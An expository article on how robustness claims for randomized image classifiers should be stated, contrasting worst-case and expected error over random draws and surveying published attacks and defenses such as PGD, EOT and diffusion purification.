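# Robustness claims for randomized and stochastic classifiers

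## What a randomized classifier is and what a robustness claim about it must cover

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. It might label a photograph "penguin", an email "spam" or a software file "malware". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose internal numbers (the weights) are set by training on labeled examples. After training, an ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always gets the same label. A randomized classifier, or stochastic classifier, draws new random numbers each time it runs, so it may label the same photograph "penguin" on one run and "chihuahua" on the next. Researchers have proposed such classifiers largely as a defense against people who tamper with inputs, and they usually report the benefit as a single percentage. The meaning of that percentage depends on several details that do not arise for a deterministic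 classifier.

### Adversarial inputs and robust accuracy

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is one that somebody has designed to make a classifier err. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives a typical example, in which a standard network correctly labels a photograph of a king penguin but labels it a chihuahua once a faint pattern is added. The authors had to magnify the pattern tenfold so that readers could see it. Such tampering also happens outside laboratories. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 cases that a commercial detector of phishing pages had set aside as uncertain.

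Any robustness claim needs a limit on what the attacker may do. The perturbation set Δ contains every change δ the attacker may make to an input. For images, the usual limit applies to each pixel separately. A pixel's color values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower all of these values at once, each by at most 8. This is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defenses, uses this limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers choose such limits so that no allowed change should alter the true label.

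The limit is a convention, and real attackers don't have to follow it. The phishers in NIST's example cropped, masked and blurred their images, which can change pixels by far more than eight steps. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that resistance to small per-pixel changes does not imply resistance to more realistic attacks, but they defend the convention because it is exact enough to test.

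For a deterministic classifier, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it labels correctly under every change in Δ. Croce and colleagues note that calculating this exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators run an attack and count the inputs that are still labeled correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might find errors that this one missed.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient, which describes how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's loss (a numerical measure of its error), and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the perturbation set, the attack moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. It repeats these steps, often dozens of times.

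Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on images that PGD had altered by up to eight intensity levels per pixel. The network labeled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. As the attack grew stronger, the same network's accuracy fell from 56.1% against a single gradient step to 50.0% against seven rounds of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

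PGD uses the model's gradient, so it requires access to the model. A white-box attacker has that access and knows the architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume the attacker has full knowledge, because a defender cannot count on keeping a method secret. They make an exception when the classifier draws new random numbers for every input. Evaluators may then assume that the attacker knows the distribution of these numbers but not their values, much as cryptographers publish an algorithm and hide the key. A random vector that the defender picks once and adds to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

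### The draw and the per-draw error

The notation f(x; r) keeps the two ingredients of a randomized classifier apart. Here x is the input and r is the draw, meaning one realization of all the random numbers that go into one run. For an input x with true label y, the per-draw error is the probability that a fresh draw gives a wrong label:

per-draw error at x = Pr over r of [ f(x; r) ≠ y ].

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, define a randomized classifier as a rule that assigns to each input a probability distribution over labels and then samples one label from it. The per-draw error on an input is the probability that the sampled label is wrong. This error is always 0 or 1 for a deterministic classifier, which is a special case, but it can take any value from 0 to 1 for a randomized classifier. An attacker can therefore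 raise the error from 0.02 to 0.4, a change that classing the input as "correct" or "misclassified" does not capture.

### Where the randomness enters

A classifier counts as randomized only if it uses randomness when it answers. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) lower the voltage of a graphics processor while a network trains, so that small arithmetic faults add noise to the learning. They then deploy the network at normal voltage, where its outputs are deterministic. The deployed network is therefore not a randomized classifier, even though its defense comes partly from noise during training.

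The simplest place for a random draw is the input. Xie and colleagues resize each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels a side, then place it at a random position on a 331-pixel canvas and fill the rest with zeros. An image resized to 310 pixels leaves 21 spare pixels in each direction, so it has 22 × 22 = 484 possible positions. Summing over all sizes gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The classifier draws a new combination for each image before running the network. Other defenses add a random number to every pixel, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

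Some defenses randomize inside the network as the input passes through it. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) lists two that act on the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Stochastic activation pruning randomly chooses which activations to keep, and noise injection adds Gaussian noise to all the activations of a chosen layer. Omidi and colleagues add methods that randomize the parameters. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random subset of units on each run, and a Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a distribution instead of storing fixed values.

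A defender can also train several complete networks and pick one at random for each input. The draw is then the index of the chosen network. With two deterministic networks and a fair coin, the per-draw error at any input is 0, 1/2 or 1.

Diffusion purification involves far more random numbers. It relies on a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise little by little. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the method under the name DiffPure. It has these steps:

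1. Shrink the incoming image slightly and add Gaussian noise, in proportions that a setting t\* controls.
2. Run the diffusion model backward from that noisy image to a clean one, in many small steps, each of which adds a little new noise of its own.
3. Give the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier and return its label.

The noise is meant to hide the attacker's faint pattern but leave the outline of the penguin visible, so that the model restores the penguin and not the pattern. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images get closer as the noise grows. But too much noise also erases what the picture shows. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on untouched images fell from 91.03% to 89.02% when they increased the noise by raising t\* from 0.075 to 0.1.

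The draw in DiffPure covers the noise of step 1 and all the noise of step 2, so an evaluator who fixes only the starting noise has not fixed the draw. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes the starting noise as the only random component, but the equations of Nie and colleagues also include noise in step 2. When Nie and colleagues replaced the noisy backward run with a deterministic one, measured robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

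Language models can also be randomized classifiers. NIST notes that generative models are also used for predictive tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible token. If the operator's software samples from these probabilities, the label at the end of the text depends on every sample. A model that writes a page of reasoning before its label samples hundreds of times for one input. Software that always takes the most probable token removes this source of randomness.

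### One draw or a vote

A system can return the label from a single draw, or it can run the classifier many times on the same input and return the most frequent label. Even with the same f and the same distribution of r, the two can have very different error rates, because voting makes the most likely label even more likely to be returned. Suppose an input has only two plausible labels and a single draw is wrong 30% of the time. A majority vote over 101 draws is then wrong less than once in ten thousand times. If an attacker raises the per-draw error to 60%, the single-draw system is still right 40% of the time, but the voting system is right only about 2% of the time.

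With infinitely many draws, the vote becomes deterministic, even though each run is random. This limit is the expected classifier. One can also average the network's scores for each label and choose the label with the highest average, as *Stochastic Security* (2020) does for a purification defense. *Stochastic Security* argues that a fair test must target the expected classifier, with enough draws to approximate it well. This argument holds for a product that averages many draws. A product that uses one draw per answer, perhaps because purification is slow, is a different system and needs its own robustness figure. Lucas and colleagues study another arrangement, in which the operator resets the random seed before every input. The noise is then the same each time, so the classifier is deterministic.

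### Why defenders hoped randomness would help

Xie and colleagues reasoned that an attack with many gradient steps fits its perturbation closely to one network, and that shifting or rescaling the image by a few pixels would spoil the fit. Even a white-box attacker could not know which of the 12,528 patterns of shifting and rescaling would come up. They reported that their random layers made a network "much more robust to adversarial images". On images chosen because the network classified them correctly, one multi-step attack cut its accuracy from 100% to 0%. When the same altered images first went through the random layers, the network classified 96.9% of them correctly. However, the attacker in that test did not know the layers existed. Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew of the layers and prepared for one or several patterns, but they dismissed an attack on all the patterns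 at once as computationally impossible. Later attackers found that averaging over a random sample of patterns was enough.

Omidi and colleagues give another reason to hope that randomness improves robustness, which is that it makes the gradients unreliable. This reason is weaker than it seems, because noisy gradients can make PGD fail and so raise the measured robust accuracy, while every harmful perturbation may still exist and be found by a better search. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which breaks a series of published defenses, concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defense unless it is used in a principled way.

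### What "70% robust" leaves open

An assurance claim is a statement about a system that the system's maker must support with evidence and that a reader will rely on, for instance when deciding whether a classifier may screen uploads without a human check. An assurance case is the document that sets out these claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. Carlini and colleagues similarly insist that research on a defense state its threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities), because otherwise no experiment could contradict a claim about the defense.

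If an assurance case states that "the classifier is 70% robust" without specifying the attack and the perturbation set, a reader can't tell what kind of number the 70% is. For example, Nie and colleagues measured 70.64% accuracy for the DiffPure defense on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, using AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. With the same settings and limit, DiffPure scored 81.40% against an attack that other researchers had designed for purification defenses. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lower one is more informative, but a stronger attack could reduce accuracy below both.

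The 70% claim also leaves out which inputs were tested. Nie and colleagues attacked only 512 images because each attack on DiffPure takes a lot of computation. With a sample that small, chance alone can move a figure near 70% by about four points either way, though they found that most rival defenses scored about the same on the subset as on the full test set. A vendor could also report either of two percentages for the same result. DiffPure labels about 89% of unattacked images correctly, so 70.64% of all images is roughly 79% of the images it labels correctly without an attack.

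For a randomized classifier, the percentage is also ambiguous because two systems with the same average can behave differently over repeated draws. Suppose two systems are attacked on 100 images. System A always classifies 70 of them correctly and always gets the other 30 wrong, while system B has a 0.3 chance of error on each draw for every image. With one draw per image, both average 70%. If the operator takes a majority vote over many draws, A stays at 70% and B rises to nearly 100%. If the attacker can instead resubmit each image until one draw fails, A still stays at 70%, but B eventually misclassifies every image.

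Recent papers report more than a percentage. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.10% robust accuracy for a randomized defense on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 100 steps of PGD with five restarts and gradients averaged over five draws. The figure falls from 79.80% as the attack lengthens from 10 steps to 100. These details specify the attack, but a reader still can't tell from them how many draws a deployed system uses for each answer, or whether five draws were enough for the attack to work at full strength.

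Croce and colleagues excluded randomized classifiers from their ranking, partly because the label can change between runs, so that "even the definition of robust accuracy differs". Their definition requires the label to be correct for every perturbation δ in the allowed set Δ. If the label also depends on a random draw r, the definition must also specify whether the attacker chooses δ before r is drawn or after seeing it.

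## Worst case and average: how their order changes the claim

A robustness claim about a randomized classifier combines a worst case over the perturbations the attacker may choose with an average or a probability over the classifier's draws. Swapping their order can change the result. For the same classifier, input and perturbation set, one order can give an error of 33% and the other 100%.

### Five statements

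Fix one input x with true label y. For each perturbation δ in the set Δ and each draw r, the classifier is either right or wrong. Let e(δ, r) be 1 if f(x + δ; r) ≠ y, and 0 if the label is correct. The average of e(δ, r) over r is the per-draw error at x + δ. An evaluator could then make any of these statements about the input:

- (a) Worst-case expected error: max over δ of E_r[ e(δ, r) ]. The attacker commits to one perturbation and the classifier draws afterwards. The number is the chance of an error under the most harmful perturbation.
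- (b) Expected worst-case error: E_r[ max over δ of e(δ, r) ]. The classifier draws first, and the attacker picks a perturbation to suit the draw. The number is the share of draws for which some perturbation works.
- (c) For every δ in Δ, Pr_r[ f(x + δ; r) = y ] ≥ 1 − τ. Whatever the attacker submits, a fresh draw gives the correct label with probability at least 1 − τ.
- (d) Pr_r[ f(x + δ; r) = y for every δ in Δ ] ≥ 1 − τ. With probability at least 1 − τ, the classifier draws an r against which no perturbation works.
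- (e) For every δ in Δ, F(x + δ) = y, where F is the expected classifier, which returns the label favored over infinitely many draws.

Here τ is the failure probability that the claim tolerates, such as 0.05.

The first two are numbers, and the other three are claims that are either true or false. Claim (c) is true exactly when (a), the worst-case expected error, is at most τ, because a limit on the expected error at every δ is also a limit on the largest of those errors. Claim (d) is true exactly when (b), the expected worst-case error, is at most τ, because the inner maximum in (b) equals 1 for precisely those draws that some perturbation can fool. Measuring (a) therefore gives an evaluator evidence for (c), but not yet for (d).

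### Which statements imply which

The worst-case expected error never exceeds the expected worst-case error. To prove this, take any single perturbation δ′. For every draw r,

e(δ′, r) ≤ max over δ of e(δ, r),

since δ′ is one of the options on the right. Averaging both sides over r gives

E_r[ e(δ′, r) ] ≤ E_r[ max over δ of e(δ, r) ].

This holds for every δ′, including the worst one, so (a) ≤ (b) for any network, noise and perturbation set.

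The proof that (d) implies (c) is similar. A draw that gives the correct label under every perturbation also gives it at x + δ′. So if such draws have total probability at least 1 − τ, the draws that give the correct label at x + δ′ also have probability at least 1 − τ, for every δ′.

The converses fail because different perturbations may fool different draws. The worst-case expected error is the probability of the largest set of draws that a single perturbation fools, while the expected worst-case error is the probability of all such sets combined. The two are equal only if a single perturbation fools almost every draw that any perturbation can fool. Real networks may come fairly close to meeting this condition. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that perturbations tend to transfer from one network to another,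 which makes it hard to build models that fail on different perturbations.

In principle, though, the gap between the two measures can be nearly 100 percentage points. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 equally likely draws, and each draw is fooled by exactly one perturbation, which fools no other draw. The worst-case expected error is then 0.1%, because any one perturbation fools at most one draw in 1,000. The expected worst-case error is 100%, because every draw has a perturbation that fools it.

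If the expected classifier F takes a vote, then (c) with any τ below 1/2 implies (e), because the correct label gets more than half of the draws at every perturbation. In the other direction, (e) implies only a weak form of (c). With two labels, the correct one can win the vote with 51% of the draws, so a single draw would be wrong 49% of the time. With ten labels, the correct one can win with 19% against 9% for each of the others, so a single draw would be wrong 81% of the time.

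### Three models and three perturbations

All five statements have different answers in the following small example. A classifier picks one of three models with equal probability. Perturbation δ₁ fools only model 1, δ₂ only model 2, and δ₃ only model 3. All three models are correct on the unaltered input and under every other allowed perturbation.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Per-draw error |
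|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | correct | correct | correct | 0 |
| x + δ₁ | wrong | correct | correct | 1/3 |
| x + δ₂ | correct | wrong | correct | 1/3 |
| x + δ₃ | correct | correct | wrong | 1/3 |

The worst-case expected error (a) is the largest entry in the last column, 1/3. No other choice of probabilities could reduce it, since at least one of the three models must have a probability of 1/3 or more. The expected worst-case error (b) is 1, because an attacker who sees which model was drawn can always choose a perturbation that fools it.

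Claim (c) holds at τ = 1/3 and fails at any smaller τ. Claim (d) fails for every τ below 1, since none of the three models withstands all three perturbations. Claim (e) holds if the system takes an exact vote, because the correct label wins by at least two to one. A vendor could thus correctly calculate a robust accuracy of 67%, 0% or 100% on this input, depending on which claim it used.

The 100% depends on the vote being exact. An exact vote takes little compute here, because the operator can run each model once. If the system instead draws three models at random with replacement, it picks model 1 at least twice with probability 7/27, so under δ₁ the vote is wrong about 26% of the time.

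It also depends on counting votes rather than averaging scores. Suppose there are two labels, and under δ₁ models 2 and 3 each give the correct label a score of 0.6, while model 1 gives it 0.1. The average is 0.43, so the averaged classifier returns the wrong label even though two of the three models are right. For whole data sets, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the worst-case expected error of picking a model at random never exceeds that of the least robust model in the collection, and they show that averaging the models' raw scores has no such guarantee.

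### Which statement the published definitions adopt

Theoretical work on randomized classifiers mostly uses (a). Pinot and colleagues let the attacker maximize the per-draw error for each input, and the average over inputs comes last:

adversarial risk = E over (x, y) of [ sup over δ of Pr_r( f(x + δ; r) ≠ y ) ].

The supremum (sup) is the maximum or, if no perturbation reaches a maximum, the value that the attacker can approach as closely as desired. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, use the same definition for a classifier that draws its model from a distribution, as do Dbouk and Shanbhag. Robust accuracy here is one minus the adversarial risk. The term "adversarial risk" does not specify the order, so a reader has to check the formula. In all three papers the supremum is outside the average over draws, so the attacker chooses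 a perturbation before the model is drawn.

Pinot and colleagues also define robustness without mentioning the correct label. A classifier is robust in this sense if no perturbation of size up to α shifts its distribution over labels by more than ε. One of their measures of this shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of labels. With that measure, they prove that an attack can raise a robust classifier's error by at most ε.

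For a network that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its input, they calculate ε = 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1, where α is the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With σ = 1 and α = 0.5, ε is about 0.20, so the attacker gains at most about 20 percentage points. This guarantee applies only to (a). Fixing the noise vector leaves a deterministic network with a shifted input, and the calculation does not limit that network's errors. The definition also does not require accuracy, since a classifier that picks labels uniformly at random has ε = 0.

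Research on Bayesian neural networks, which draw their weights from a distribution, generally puts the draw first. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) consider the probability, over the random weights, that a region T around a test input contains a point where the network's prediction differs from its prediction on the test input. If that probability is at most η, they call the network robust with probability at least 1 − η. This is claim (d), with η in place of τ and the network's own prediction in place of the true label.

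Their procedure follows the same order. They draw one set of weights, which yields an ordinary deterministic network, and run a formal verifier that decides whether any point in T changes the prediction. They repeat this with new weights and record the share of networks that fail. To estimate the probability to within θ, with at most a γ chance of a larger error, a standard bound requires more than ln(2/γ)/(2θ²) networks. That is 738 networks for an error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, and verifying each one is slow. Cardelli and colleagues therefore recalculate the required number after every sample, which lets them stop much earlier when the probability is near 0 or 1.

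Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define (d) and (e) side by side. What they call probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights gives a safe output on every point of T:

P_safe(T, S) = Pr_w[ f^w(x) ∈ S for every x in T ],

where S is the set of safe outputs. What they call decision robustness is claim (e) with averaged scores: for every x in T, the label with the highest average score must be safe.

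Their bounds on both hold with certainty, whereas an estimate from sampled networks has some chance of being wrong. For P_safe, they take small boxes of weights and calculate the range of outputs that any weights in a box can produce on any input in T. If the whole range is safe, the box's probability counts toward a lower bound on P_safe. Boxes that are certainly unsafe give an upper bound in the same way. An exact value is impractical to compute, as *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the problem is NP-complete even for a single fixed set of weights. The paper also lists "probabilistic safety" and "adversarial robustness" as other names for the same quantity, which is one more reason to check the formula.

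A certificate that Wicker and colleagues report shows how little (e) can imply about a single draw. For a photograph of a 50 km/h sign and a classifier with two labels, they prove that the average score of the correct label stays at or above 0.81 for every change of up to 2/255 per color value. The averaged classifier is therefore always right on these images, but the chance that one network drawn at random is right can be lower than 0.81. With two labels, a wrong network gives the correct label a score of at most 0.5, and a right one gives it at most 1. If p is the share of networks that are right, then p + 0.5(1 − p) ≥ 0.81, so p ≥ 0.62. For a system that draws one network per answer and returns its top label, the certificate supports (c) only at τ = 0.38.

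A high P_safe is the strongest result, since (d) implies (c) at the same τ and, if τ is below 1/2, also implies (e) for an exact vote. A low P_safe is harder to interpret. For example, the three-model classifier has a P_safe of 0, but an attacker who cannot see the draw succeeds only a third of the time.

### The second average, over test inputs

All five statements concern a single input, but a published robustness figure averages over a test set. For (a), this figure is 1 minus the average of the inputs' worst-case expected errors. Swapping the averages over inputs and draws does not change the result, but swapping the maximum with either average can. The maximum stays inside the average over inputs because the attacker chooses a new perturbation for each input.

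Meunier and colleagues give an example that can be worked by hand. Inputs are points on a line. Half of the data lies at 0 and has the label −1. The other half has the label +1 and is split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and another answers +1 only to the right of 1/2. Each misclassifies a quarter of the data without an attack and all of it under attack.

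Suppose the system picks one of the two classifiers at random for each input. The attacker can move a point at 0 to −1, which fools the first classifier, or to 1, which fools the second, so either attack succeeds with probability 1/2. The attacker can move a point at −1 or 1 to 0, where both classifiers answer −1, so that attack always succeeds. The adversarial risk is the average of 1/2 and 1, which is 3/4. The reported robust accuracy of 25% doesn't show that attacks succeed half the time on one class and every time on the other. If the attacker moves the point after learning which classifier was drawn, the risk is 1.

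The spread of error across inputs matters when the operator takes a vote, which helped system B in the earlier example but not system A, although both had a mean error of 0.30. A vote can even lower robust accuracy. Suppose a two-label classifier has a worst-case expected error slightly above 0.5 on just under 60% of inputs and zero on the rest. The mean is again 0.30, which gives a robust accuracy of 70% without a vote. An exact vote fails on all of the vulnerable inputs, so robust accuracy falls to little more than 40%. The mean does limit how many inputs can have a high error. With a mean of 0.30, at most 60% of inputs can have an error of 0.5 or more, and at most a third can have an error of 0.9 or more.

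An evaluator can keep more of this information by reporting the share of inputs whose worst-case expected error is at most some threshold τ. These are the inputs for which claim (c) holds. The 2019 paper by Pinot and colleagues uses a definition of this kind, under which a classifier is robust if the share of inputs for which some perturbation of size up to α shifts the distribution over labels by more than ε is at most γ. This definition sets the attacker's budget (α), the tolerated effect on one input (ε) and the tolerated share of exceptions (γ) separately.

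### Names for who moves first

The same problem arises with online algorithms, which must answer each request before seeing the next one, as when a computer decides which page to remove from a full cache. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, describe a randomized algorithm as a probability distribution over deterministic ones, much as f(x; r) is a collection of deterministic classifiers with a random index. They classify adversaries by what the adversary has seen when it chooses a request. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but writes the whole sequence of requests before the algorithm starts. An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the answers to earlier ones.

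How much randomness helps depends on the adversary. Theorists score a caching algorithm by comparing its cache misses with those of a planner who knows all requests in advance. For a cache of 100 pages, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than 100 times the planner's misses, while a randomized one can guarantee about 5.2 times against an oblivious adversary. The strongest adversary that Ben-David and colleagues consider is adaptive and may also wait until the end to plan its own optimal answers. They prove that if a randomized algorithm achieves a guarantee against this adversary, some deterministic algorithm achieves the same guarantee.

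Streaming algorithms, which summarize data too large to store, show why the order matters. In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, Woodruff and Zhou (2026) describe a method for estimating the squared length of a long list of numbers, x₁² + … + xₙ². It draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for each position, multiplies each number by its sign, adds up the results, and squares the total. For any list that does not depend on the signs, the estimate is right on average because the cross terms average to zero. But if a list of 1,000 entries, each +1 or −1, matches the signs exactly, no cross terms cancel, and the estimate is 1,000,000 when the true value is 1,000. Such a list exists for every draw of the signs, even though the average guarantee holds for every list fixed in advance.

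In *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model*, Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues (2022) study an adversary who sees the algorithm's entire internal state and all the random bits it has used so far, whereas a black-box adversary sees only the outputs. In each round, however, the white-box adversary submits its input before the algorithm draws new random bits.

Under these definitions, the order of worst case and average for a classifier depends on what the attacker knows and on whether the system makes a fresh, independent draw for every answer or keeps one draw for many answers. The table gives the quantity that limits the attacker's chance of success on any one answer.

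| Attacker | Sees before choosing δ | Fresh draw per answer | One draw kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | the model and the distribution of r | (a) | (a) |
| Adaptive, black-box | also earlier answers | (a) | between (a) and (b) |
| White-box, in the streaming sense | also the internal state and past draws | (a) | (b) |
| Known-draw | also the draw for this answer | (b) | (b) |

The entry is "between (a) and (b)" because answers can leak the draw. Ajtai and colleagues cite an attack in which a black-box adversary gradually learns the random matrix inside a streaming algorithm from its outputs alone. If every answer uses a fresh draw, earlier answers give no information about the next draw, but an attacker allowed many tries can wait for a draw on which the attack succeeds. In research on classifiers, by contrast, even a "white-box" attacker has not necessarily seen any draws.

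Whether the attack comes before or after the model is drawn is a separate question from which side chooses its strategy first. Meunier and colleagues study the second question as a game. In one version the defender announces a distribution over models and the attacker responds. In the other, the attacker announces how it will alter the data and the defender responds. They prove that the two versions have the same value if both sides may randomize. In their example on the line, if the attacker announces that it will always move the points at 0 to the right, the defender can switch to the classifier that this move does not fool, which cuts the risk from 3/4 to 1/2. If the attacker instead flips a coin to choose the direction for each of those points, the risk stays at 3/4, even if the defender knows about the coin. Either side can therefore announce the right random strategy first without losing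 anything, but if the defender reveals which model was drawn, the risk rises to 1.

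## What the attacker knows about the random draw

A classifier usually gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that calculates a sequence of random-looking values from a starting value called the seed. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, point out that two copies of the same generator produce the same sequence if they start from the same seed. An attacker who knows the seed and how many values the classifier has used can therefore compute the next draw before choosing a perturbation. Then only the expected worst-case error (b) limits how often the attack can succeed, and the worst-case expected error (a) may be far too low.

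### Seeds, sessions and generators

Ordinary engineering choices determine whether (a) or (b) applies. The table gives the quantity that limits the attacker's chance of success on any one answer.

| How the system draws | Seed stays secret | Attacker knows the seed |
|---|---|---|
| New draw per answer, strong generator | (a) | (b) |
| New draw per answer, weak generator | (a) until the attacker works out the generator's state, then (b) | (b) |
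| One draw per session | (a) for the first answer, then between (a) and (b) | (b) |
| Same seed before every input | as for a session, but one that never ends | (b) |

In the last row, the draw is always r₀. The error on an input is then the maximum of e(δ, r₀) over δ, which is 0 or 1, and (b) is the average of this error over all the seeds the operator might have picked. An evaluator should attack the seed in use, because it may be better or worse than average. A fixed seed does have the advantage that an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an input.

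A secret seed protects the draw only if the attacker can't guess it. If an operator seeds the generator from a clock that counts milliseconds, and a white-box attacker knows the start time falls within a ten-second window, there are only 10,000 possible seeds. The attacker can run a copy of the classifier with each seed and compare its labels with those of the real system. If the attacker sends inputs that get either of two labels about equally often, each label the real system returns rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so 20 labels will almost always identify the right one.

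The choice of random number generator also matters. Dahiya and colleagues explain that cryptographic generators typically mix in randomness from hardware, so an attacker has to defeat both the algorithm and the hardware source. Machine-learning software needs far more random values and usually favors speed. The PyTorch library runs a counter through a cipher that its designers weakened to make it faster, and the NumPy library defaults to a generator called PCG64. Dahiya and colleagues call PCG64 cryptographically secure, although they themselves say that NIST's test suite measures only how bad a generator is. Passing statistical tests does not prove that nobody can recover a generator's state.

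### Diffusion purification with known noise

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the random draw. They built a purification defense in the style of DiffPure and tested it against four attackers, all of whom knew the model's weights. One attacker also knew the exact values of the starting noise, one knew those of the noise in the backward run, one knew both, and one knew neither. They tested each altered image with the same noise values the attacker had been given. The test used 1,024 CIFAR-10 images and limited the alterations to 8/255.

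| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Starting noise | 45.41% |
| Backward noise | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

The attacker with no knowledge of the noise ran 20 steps of PGD and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). This attack aims at (a), so 47.27% is an upper bound on the robust accuracy that corresponds to (a), apart from sampling error. The attacker who knows all the noise aims at (b), for which 16.80% is an upper bound. The two middle rows fall in between. If the attacker knows a part r₁ of the draw but not the rest, r₂, the relevant error is

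E over r₁ of [ max over δ of E over r₂ of e(δ, r₁, r₂) ].

When the attacker knew only the starting noise, the defense's score fell by about 2 points, which could be chance with a sample this small. It fell by 12 points when the attacker knew only the backward noise, and by 30 when the attacker knew both. Keeping one kind of noise secret helped more when the attacker already knew the other. Hiding the starting noise then saved about 18 points, and hiding the backward noise saved about 29.

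A second version of the defense has a deterministic backward run, so the starting noise is its only randomness. Its robust accuracy was 42.19% against an attacker who did not know that noise, but it lost nearly all its robustness against one who did. Liu and colleagues conclude that randomness is the main source of robustness in diffusion purification and that the model's ability to remove a perturbation can be weak. Adding noise to the backward run in DiffPure itself also raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.26% to 85.25%.

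*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) also cites the 16.8% figure from Liu and colleagues. In Liu and Wei's own CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy was 71.9% against plain PGD and 59.3% against PGD with EOT, and fell to 23.7% when they fixed all the noise during both attack and test. On ImageNet, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. The ImageNet attacks used an approximate gradient, so an exact one might reduce both figures further.

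They also made perturbations under one fixed draw and tested them under another. The perturbations mostly did not work, and accuracy was 77.4%. Perturbations often transfer between separately trained networks, but they transfer poorly between draws of this defense, which is the condition for a large gap between (a) and (b).

Liu and Wei call the robustness that disappears with fixed noise "gradient masking", meaning that the defense only hides the useful gradient from the attacker. They reason that EOT designs its perturbation for the average over draws, while the test uses a single draw. They count only the remaining 23.7% as genuine. This is the right figure if attackers can learn the draw. If they can't, they should attack the average over draws, and the test isn't flawed just because it doesn't match an attacker who sees the draw. Part of the gap may still come from a weak search. When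 Liu and colleagues increased their attack to 200 steps and 20 draws, the 47.27% fell to 41.02%.

### Diffusion purification with a fixed seed

Lucas and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a similar idea. They reset DiffPure's seed before each input so the starting noise was always the same, then attacked this version with A-PGD, a variant of PGD from the AutoAttack suite. Robust accuracy was 67% with one seed, 83% when the system alternated between two seeds, and 88% with fresh noise. Three seeds were enough to match fresh noise. Since one seed preserved about three quarters of the robustness, they attribute most of it to the denoising rather than the randomness. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, only about a third of the robustness remained when the attacker knew all the noise.

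Attack strength probably explains much of the disagreement. DiffPure labels about 89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so an attack that leaves accuracy at 88% has barely lowered it. Against the same defense, Liu and colleagues measured 55.96% with their usual attack and 48.93% with the longer one. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another purification defense, reports 45.83% for DiffPure. Lucas and colleagues do not state the perturbation limit for their DiffPure test, and a smaller limit would also produce higher accuracy.

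Gradient quality is another likely cause. A backward run can take hundreds of steps, and computing its exact gradient normally means storing the results of every step. Nie and colleagues avoided this by reconstructing the gradient with a method that *NADD* (2026) notes is not exact. Lucas and colleagues used the published code of each defense. Liu and colleagues instead computed exact gradients, recalculating intermediate results to save memory. Their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from the published 70.64% to 55.96%. *ADBM* took the same approach with more draws and steps. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the gradient, since both also changed other parts of the attack.

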